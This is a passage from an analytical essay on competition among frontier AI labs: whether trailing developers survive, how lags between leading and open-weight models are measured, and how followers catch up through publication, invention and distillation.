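The data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices in the race.

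The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a logistic regression coefficient of about 0.6).

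The experiment offers much weaker evidence that falling behind makes people reckless than that they match a reckless rival, and even the matching is a correlation. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048). When players' first-round choices were left out of the analysis, the figure fell to about 27 percent and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). If the player's own last move had been Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Players could not quit, so the experiment can't show whether those who fall behind drop out.

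Other experiments let people stop investing. Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers' 1987 model in a paper also titled *Racing with uncertainty* and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, got results closer to the theory. They used a race much like the third model of Fudenberg and colleagues, except that both players gained an extra step whenever both invested. Tied players made the most effort, leaders made less, and followers made the least.

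Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that computer disk-drive makers trailing the leader innovated more. One explanation is that a leader's better product mostly replaces sales of its own older ones, while a follower's takes customers from other firms. The same could apply to AI labs, but a disk-drive maker that fell behind one year could win customers back the next. A lab that thought it was about to lose permanently might behave differently.

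### Running out of money

Training costs are the first financial reason to expect few developers to survive. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite estimates that the compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and that spending on compute for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year. A lab pays this cost however many customers it has, and serving each additional customer is cheap by comparison. If a lab spends as much on training as the leader but has a tenth of the customers, its training cost per customer is ten times as high. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a lab that sells to many industries can spread the cost further.

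Whether rising frontier costs drive labs out depends on how fast the market grows. Suppose customers pay AI labs a surplus of $60 billion a year over what it costs to run the models, and staying at the frontier costs each lab $10 billion a year. The market can then support six labs. If frontier costs triple and the surplus only doubles, it can support four. If the surplus quadruples instead, it can support eight. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

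Competition can shrink the surplus. When several labs sell nearly identical models, each has a reason to undercut the others until prices barely cover the cost of running the models, which leaves nothing to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra thought the leading labs were close to this point in November 2024. By then, OpenAI had cut the cost per unit of GPT-4's output by 92 percent in less than twenty months.

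A lab in this position depends on outside funding, and it fails when its funders lose confidence. This can happen to a leading lab too. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future compute contracts if its revenue did not grow faster.

Contracts for compute and funding can further disadvantage a follower. A well-funded leader can reserve scarce chips, and researchers prefer to work where the chips are. Cloud companies may also compete with the labs they supply. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2024 while developing its own models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to strangle OpenAI. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that October, it insisted that investors not fund its rivals.

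A company with other income is much harder to bankrupt. Meta could give away its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising, and Google can pay for several bad years out of its search business. A small developer could stay in business by leaving the frontier race and adapting an open-weight model that someone else paid to train. But cheap open-weight models also push down the prices other labs can charge, which makes it harder for anyone to recover the cost of a frontier model.

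### When customers settle on one supplier

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, until only one or a few survived and collected monopoly profits. Economists call this tipping. It happens when having more customers makes a product better or cheaper, which attracts still more customers.

AI models have only some of the features that made those markets tip. A ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up, whereas a social network is useless without other people on it. Conversations with users provide training data, though Korinek and Vipra say that this is not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from user data can favour the lagging firm if additional data loses its value quickly enough.

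Users' habits are a better reason to expect the market to tip toward one developer. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39 percent of spending on generative AI. Microsoft, which was selling OpenAI's models, had another 30 percent, and Google had 7 percent. By November 2024, sixteen labs had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, yet OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue even though its technical lead was gone.

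Business customers seem less attached. Several told Axios in spring 2026 that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments so they could switch models, and executives at several Wall Street banks said they were focusing on offering employees more than one model. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, had just expanded its customers' access to OpenAI's models. An investor in both labs told Axios that some customers would have to shop around for pricing and compliance reasons.

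But a bank will keep a second supplier only if that supplier's model can do the job. Korinek and Vipra compared the two top-ranked models in November 2024 and calculated that people would prefer OpenAI's answer to Google's about 55 percent of the time. A customer loses very little by switching between products that similar. If one model could run a research department and the next best could not, customers would have much less reason to divide their spending. Their wish for several suppliers therefore protects developers just behind the leader, but probably does little for those far behind.

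### What has happened to followers since 2023

In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead over every other model. Several developers have since fallen behind, with different outcomes. The table is based on Korinek and Vipra, Axios, and the September 2026 scores from Artificial Analysis.

| Developer | How it was behind | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Far behind OpenAI in 2023 | Briefly took first place on a leading leaderboard in August 2024, and overtook OpenAI again after autumn 2025 |
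| xAI | Founded only in March 2023 | Had a top-three model within 17 months |
| Anthropic | Ranked fourth in November 2024 | Overtook OpenAI in revenue from businesses by spring 2026 |
| OpenAI | Lost the lead to Google and then Anthropic in 2025–26 | Returned to the top group with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and was level with Anthropic in September |
| Meta | Behind the frontier with its first Llama model in February 2023 | Reached the top ten by late 2024, fell back in 2025, and was five points behind the leaders in September 2026 |
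| Inflection AI | Could not keep up with rising costs | Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024 |
| Adept and Character.AI | Could not keep up with rising costs | Made similar deals with Amazon and Google in 2024 |

Meta had the most public setback of the large companies. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. Two months later, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. It then released a new family of models called Muse. Meta's advertising business paid for both attempts, but an independent lab might not have had the money for a second one.

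The smaller companies had no such cushion. Microsoft paid $650 million to license Inflection's technology as part of a deal to hire its staff. Korinek and Vipra think that the rising cost of frontier models, and the shrinking number of developers the market could support, played an important role in all three deals. These companies could have ended up in such deals without being hopelessly behind in their research. Their staff went on to work for companies still in the race, so much of what a developer knows can survive after it disappears.

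The two labs that attracted the most money have survived as independent companies. By November 2024, Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI, which investors had valued at $157 billion the month before. Anthropic had backing from Amazon and Google's parent company. According to Axios, Anthropic aimed to reach $30 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 and got there eight months early. At about the same time, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users. Anthropic had gone from fourth place in late 2024 to being a financial leader in about eighteen months, which would be surprising if falling behind meant elimination.

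### Why survival so far is weak evidence

These cases show that a lab a few months behind can survive in an ordinary market and even take the lead. But the labs that caught up were chasing leaders whose advantage was small and temporary. No lab has yet reached a point after which its lead keeps growing, so these cases don't show what would happen to its competitors.

Followers also survive partly because people think the race is still open. Investors cover a lab's losses in the hope that it will eventually lead, and Meta would have had little reason to spend billions on starting again if it had thought first place was permanently taken. If one lab clearly won, investors would lose that hope and could stop funding the others within months. Labs with plenty of customers might then close because their revenue had never covered the cost of training.

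The failures of 2024 are also weak evidence that the first developer to reach a finish line would eliminate everyone else. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI ran into high costs while the lead in AI was still changing hands. Small developers can therefore fail without any finish line, but their failures are little evidence of what would happen to companies as large as Google or Meta.

A follower could also survive after another developer wins the race. The leader might not have enough chips to serve everyone, or it might keep its best models for its own research and leave much of the market to others. Governments might pay for a second supplier to avoid depending on one company. Even then, the follower might struggle to pay for frontier research, since investors would no longer fund it in the hope that it would win the race.

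## How long leads last

The third premise of the case for withholding is that a leader can keep a lead of today's size until it reaches the finish line. Researchers have measured current leads mostly by comparing open-weight models with the best closed ones, since outsiders can test both. Their estimates for 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months, and much of that variation comes from the choice of tests.

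### Measuring a lag

Like Raschka, Epoch AI measures a lag from the date when a leader first scored as high as the follower. The scores come from its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index when it came out on April 20, 2026. The first closed model to pass that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on November 18, 2025, and scored 153.5. Kimi was five months behind.

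The gap in scores on a given day is different from the lag in time. On April 20 the best closed model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, about six points above Kimi. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap jumped to almost eight points, while Kimi's lag had grown by three days.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage of the score, but a small percentage can correspond to a lag of many months. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6 percent behind American ones in June 2026, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October the figure was about 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

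A formula from educational testing shows how. In a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, took the chance that a model solves a task to be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. On CAISI's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek solves 95 percent of some easy tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve 99.6 percent of them, a gap of less than five points. If DeepSeek solves 30 percent of some harder tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve 86 percent. The same difference in ability looks tiny or enormous depending on how hard the tests are, and percentage gaps shrink as models approach full marks.

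### Measured lags

Epoch AI and two government bodies have made most of the careful estimates. CAISI followed its DeepSeek evaluation with an *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026.

| Measured by | Follower | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since January 2023 | Many, combined | 3 |
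| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Many, combined | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Benchmarks in four fields | 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 |

For its first estimate, Epoch plotted the best open-weight score and the best overall score over time, then averaged the time gap between the two lines. The average gap was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

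For its second estimate, Epoch took the best open-weight model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This rule favors followers, because noisier scores make it easier for a follower to count as having caught up. If the follower has to score strictly higher, the average lag is six months instead of four. The rise from three months to four is poor evidence that followers were falling further behind, because the earlier estimate had a wide interval and the method changed.

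CAISI compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier American models and found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On cyber tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only four months before GLM-5.2.

AISI used two kinds of cyber test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did as well on these as the best models released four months before it. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has far fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI had found lags of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

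Other cyber estimates fall in the same range. Lyptus Research, which rates tasks by how long they would take a person, found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Epoch's October figure suggests the lag stopped shrinking after the summer, though Epoch and AISI use different tests.

### How the tests affect the answer

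Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a much larger model than K2.6, on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in a test of front-end coding. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated Kimi K3's lag on two indexes. On Artificial Analysis's it was about a month and a half. On Epoch's, where Kimi K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5, it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Artificial Analysis gave 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, at which Kimi K3 was strong. Epoch's index also draws on hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

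Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score by more than its general ability. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which are private, it was eight months behind. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it did not choose them to make DeepSeek look bad.

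GLM-5.2's coding scores suggest the same thing. It was about four percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, and 18 points behind on PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language.

A comparison across 17 benchmarks found this pattern in many more models. It measured how long after a closed model first crossed a score threshold an open-weight model crossed the same one. The recent lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Part of the difference may come from how people run the private tests. To keep the questions secret, they often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and a badly configured host lowers the score. That can't explain CAISI's result, since CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on cloud servers it had set up itself and first checked that it could reproduce one of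 the company's published scores.

A model that does well on fair tests may still be less useful at work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but that they and others at the research firm SemiAnalysis still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around its model, but largely to benchmarks being a weak substitute for real tasks. One firm's preference is only anecdotal evidence, but it fits the private test results.

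These biases mostly make followers look closer than they are. AISI mentions a smaller bias in the other direction. It did not tune its set-up to get the most out of open-weight models, so it probably underrates them slightly. For general ability, a lag of five to eight months in mid-2026 seems more believable than one of six weeks.

### The gap closes and then reopens

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, because a test that separates good models from bad ones in one era is too easy in the next. The first was the era of early scaling, from 2022 to 2024. The second was the era of reasoning models, and the third, which began in 2025, is the era of agents that carry out long tasks with tools. For each era, they measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model.

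OpenAI began the reasoning era with o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched it 8.5 months later. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catch-up time halves with each era, which would put catch-up time in the first era at roughly 17 months.

Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the last halving depends on measuring from Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 came out within three weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on these tests. Measured from GPT-5.2, catch-up time fell by less than a third. Both catch-up times are shorter than the one for the reasoning era, so the advantage from a single new model now seems to last about half a year.

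A leader can keep its advantage longer than that if it keeps starting new eras. Llama 3.1-405B closed the first gap in July 2024. Seven weeks later OpenAI released o1-preview, and open-weight models were behind again, on harder tests. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Followers catch up with a particular model by working out what its developer did, but by then the developer may be doing something else.

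A new gap may have opened in 2026. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began. It warns that its lag figure of four to seven months does not predict when open-weight models will match them. Kimi K3 had not matched them by July. In a joint evaluation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), it reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. When the task was to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, the best models gained full control in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

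The usual, backward-looking measure of a lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, so it misses such a jump at first. A leader deciding whether to publish needs to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long its rivals will take to reach its present level. The two lags are equal if the follower makes the same progress at the same speed, but only the backward-looking lag can be measured at the time. scaling01 points out that Mythos Preview had no effect on Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because Kimi K3 was far below Mythos Preview's level. scaling01 extended the trends on Epoch's index and expected Moonshot to reach that level about 8.6 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Z.ai after about 8.8. The trend for China's best models as a group gave 11 months.

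The frontier has since moved again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November. An open-weight model would need about 166 to restore the spring's eight-point gap, over ten points more than Kimi K3's preliminary score. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the lag for Chinese models at up to nine months. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is far lower, at 64 days when it was released in early November, so the latest estimates disagree at least as much as the earlier ones did.

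### Leads among the top three labs

These lags all measure how far followers trailed the best closed model at the time, whoever made it. American labs have stayed ahead as a group, but the lead has passed back and forth among them. Scores and release dates published by Epoch in May 2026 show which company had the best public model on Epoch's index, and for how long.

| Company | Took the lead on | With | Days in the lead |
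|---|---|---|---|
| Google | November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | 70 |
| Google | February 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6) | 14 |
| OpenAI | March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | At least 75 |

Most of these differences are too small to be sure of. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for Gemini 3 Pro and the standard GPT-5.2 both run from about 151 to 161, so OpenAI may not have overtaken Google in December. Anthropic never held first place during these months, but its Opus 4.6 was within a point of the record when it came out. Such leads are also hard to measure because new models arrive so often. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 213 days in the first era.

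Under Gan's contest formula, a lead of a few weeks can be worth much less than a lead of several months, unless the race is very sensitive to arrival dates. American labs are months ahead of Chinese labs but only weeks ahead of one another.

### The part of a lead that outsiders can't see

These lags are based on release dates, but leading labs often have their models for months before releasing them. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They suppose that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026. If so, Anthropic waited 114 days to release Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model derived from Mythos.

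These delays can't simply be added to the measured lag, because followers don't release their models on the day they finish them either. If the leader waits a months and the follower waits b months, then

internal lag = public lag + a − b

Suppose the public lag is five months and the follower waits one month before release, which is only a guess. If the leader waits about 3.7 months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the internal lag is 7.7 months. If the leader waits about 7.2 months, as with GPT-4, it is over 11 months. If both developers wait equally long, the internal lag equals the public lag. scaling01 suggests that American labs' more thorough safety testing might add another month to the gap, which is much less than the correction in either example.

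GPT-4 and Mythos are probably unusual, since a lab has more reason to hold back a model that is far better than anything on the market. Part of the delay before release also gives the lab no useful lead, because a model that has just finished its main training often needs months of further work before even its own developer can rely on it.

A better starting date for Mythos Preview is February 24, 2026, when Anthropic's employees got access to it, though their version may have differed from the one announced on April 7. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's index at 161, higher than any score in the table above. Anthropic may well have had the best model while Google and OpenAI were alternating in first place among public models, but outsiders don't know what unreleased models those two companies had then.

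OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 58 days after Anthropic's staff got access to it. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent on PortBench, against 80 for Mythos Preview, and 71 percent on a set of hacking puzzles, against 66. Mythos Preview was well ahead at developing working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, with 57 percent against 41. OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it, so Anthropic's hidden lead on the first two tests was shorter than 58 days.

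## How followers catch up

The fourth premise of the case for withholding research is that publishing it would noticeably shorten a leader's lead. That depends on how followers learn what they know. They can discover a method themselves, read about it in a paper, hire someone who has used it, or see from a finished product that something is possible. They can also train their models on the leader's outputs or steal its files. A lab that stops publishing removes only its own papers from these sources.

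### What know-how is worth in months

Followers need know-how most when they are short of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Better training methods can make up for some of the difference, so researchers often describe them as multiplying a lab's "effective compute". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, puts the gain at about threefold a year, as Aschenbrenner did. The compute used in frontier training runs also grows about fivefold a year, so effective compute grows roughly fifteenfold.

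These figures give a crude way to turn know-how into months. If the frontier advances fifteenfold in twelve months, a G-fold gain in effective compute is worth

months = 12 × ln G / ln 15

| Gain in effective compute | Example | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | One very good method (an assumed figure) | 1.8 months |
| 3 times | A year of new methods | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | A several-fold saving from some other source | 6.1 months |
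| 10 times | The compute gap that Epoch considers | 10.2 months |

A follower with all the leader's methods and a tenth of its compute should therefore be about ten months behind. The most credible estimates of the lag in mid-2026 were five to eight months, so followers either have more than a tenth of the leader's compute or get something from the leader besides its methods.

Know-how may be worth less than this at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score y on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted

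ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + compute + period + developer + remainder

The compute term grows with the logarithm of the compute used in training. The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time, so it captures methods that the whole field has adopted. The developer term captures what makes one company's models consistently better than their compute would predict. The remainder is specific to each model.

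Compute explained 32 percent of the differences in score across all the models, and 45 percent across models from ten major developers. Depending on which models the researchers included, company technique explained 14 to 34 percent and shared progress 3 to 10 percent. The remaining 32 to 47 percent came from differences between individual models that these factors did not explain.

Compute mattered far more for the best models. It accounted for 77 percent of the top model's performance in the first period and 88 percent in the last. Between those periods, shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5, while the top model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side of the equation, so the extra compute added about 2.9 and shared progress about 0.7.

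This comparison probably exaggerates the role of compute. The top model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 was already available and much better. Compute at the real frontier therefore probably grew more slowly. The data also stop in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, which probably misses much of the trial-and-error training that reasoning models need.

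The results for smaller models are more relevant to followers. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, and companies' own techniques and shared progress contributed about equally. A company's own techniques therefore seem to help more with matching a level others have already reached than with setting a new record.

### Inventing and reading

Epoch considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could keep up: copying the leader's methods, learning from the leader's models, and inventing methods faster than the leader does. Only the third could take the lab past the leader.

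A shortage of compute gives a lab good reason to invent. DeepSeek developed a memory-saving model design called MLA and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO that uses less compute. A lab with small training runs also wastes less compute when a risky idea fails. But testing ideas takes compute, and AI labs use most of theirs for experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for cost of living. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and it expects labs with little compute to invent more slowly than the leaders.

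Independent discovery matters more among the leaders. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company*, Buck and Anders discuss the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before DeepMind published them. By not publishing, DeepMind could have kept the laws from labs that had not run similar experiments, but not from OpenAI or Anthropic.

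A follower can get far before the leader publishes its methods, as happened with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing only some general features of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published the details on the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. Not having them earlier delayed the academics and probably made their system less accurate.

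Even a complete paper doesn't let a follower catch up immediately. A follower that understood every method in a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own version, while the leader kept improving its models. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, and they would have little reason to do so if they could just copy what works.

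Papers also help the leader, whose researchers read what followers publish. Epoch cites an economic study in which a 10 percent increase in research by other firms working on similar technology was associated with a 2 to 3 percent increase in a firm's own market value. That benefit is substantial, but Epoch doubts that one of this size could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

### How reasoning models spread

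OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. In its announcement, the company said it had taught the model to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers found by trial and error. It also showed that scores improved with more of this training and with more time to reason. It did not publish the algorithm or the training data, and users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning.

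DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek released the full R1 on January 20, 2025, the same day Moonshot released Kimi k1.5. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch has also heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

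These companies had only a general description of OpenAI's recipe and proof that it worked, but that was enough to justify devoting researchers' time and compute to the idea. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon broke after the first one did. A lab can't prevent this by withholding papers, because the product also shows that the idea works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of a reasoning model as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

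Other labs took longer to match o1 than to build a similar model. An updated R1 reached o1-preview's level on Cloutier and colleagues' tests 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. The details OpenAI withheld may explain some of the extra time, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

OpenAI seems to have gained more time by keeping o1 secret before its release than by hiding the method afterwards. Q*, an early version of the work, existed by November 2023, and Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept o1's abilities secret for ten months. R1 came out four months after o1's release. Buck and Anders have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about this kind of training. A lab that makes such a mistake could publish something valuable because it thinks its competitors already know it.

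DeepSeek, a follower, then made the method public anyway by releasing R1's weights with a paper on how it had trained the model. In the paper, DeepSeek reported that a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate, still learned to reason at length. From then on, OpenAI's secrecy protected only what OpenAI did differently or better. A leader that withholds its research can't stop others from publishing what they work out about its methods.

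DeepSeek may also have trained its models on output from OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Just Security, a law and policy publication, reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service for developers. After R1 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation.

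### Learning from the leader's models

Distillation requires access to the leader's model but not to its methods. A follower sends the model many tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. The answers are much more useful when they include the reasoning behind them.

In one experiment, *The Distillation Game* (2026) used reasoning from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models to train a small open-weight model. The small model solved fewer than 1 percent of a set of school arithmetic problems before training, 3 percent after training on questions and final answers, and 52 to 55 percent after training on the larger models' reasoning. The difference was much smaller on harder mathematics, where it solved 11 percent after training on final answers alone and 12 to 16 percent after training on the reasoning. Training on summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than training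 on the full version. Showing users only a summary, as OpenAI did with o1, therefore makes distillation less effective but does not prevent it.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves and found the evidence patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, the apparent saving was several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test, so the estimate depends heavily on the benchmark. The open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size after learning from a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI distilled GPT-5 into the smaller GPT-5 mini, and people preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time.

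Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. In the table above, a fourfold saving is equivalent to about six months, which would reduce a ten-month lag to about four. The lags that researchers have measured fall between four and ten months. This is only a rough check, since outsiders don't know the actual size of either the compute gap or the saving.

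Distillation works less well as the learner gets smaller. R1 solved 80 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems. After learning from R1, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 73 percent, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 29 percent. Distilled models may also do well on particular benchmarks but worse at everything else. A follower that wants a strong reasoning model probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning, in which its model learns from its own mistakes.

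A leading lab can hinder distillation by no longer selling its best model, but not by withholding its papers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which the general public can use. Buck and Anders suspect that distillation makes followers look closer than they are, because a follower can have a good model while its own methods are further behind. If leaders kept more of their models private, the measured gap might widen even if their methods became no more secret.

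### The dispute over distillation

The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which in February accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was allegedly responsible for 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during this campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Epoch estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that models process. By comparison, distilling R1 into the Qwen models took only about 4 billion.

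Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported Anthropic's next accusation in June. In September Anthropic put Alibaba's total at over 151 million exchanges between May and July, and named seven Chinese companies in all. It alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved its answers for training. Alibaba allegedly also used Claude to help build its training systems and study new model designs, which is close to the kind of catching up Whitfill describes.

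The same month, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, warned in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that distillation was the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". In April, Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to be on OpenAI's board, had told senators that distillation was a real help to Chinese developers, but she thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they follow so quickly (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). She considered several other causes at least as important, including theft and the developers' own inventions.

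The agencies base their conclusion on how large and sophisticated the campaigns were, but a company can make millions of requests without owing most of its progress to them. The agencies also list Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both models came out after the original R1. They may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, in which case this part of their evidence can't explain how DeepSeek first caught up with o1.

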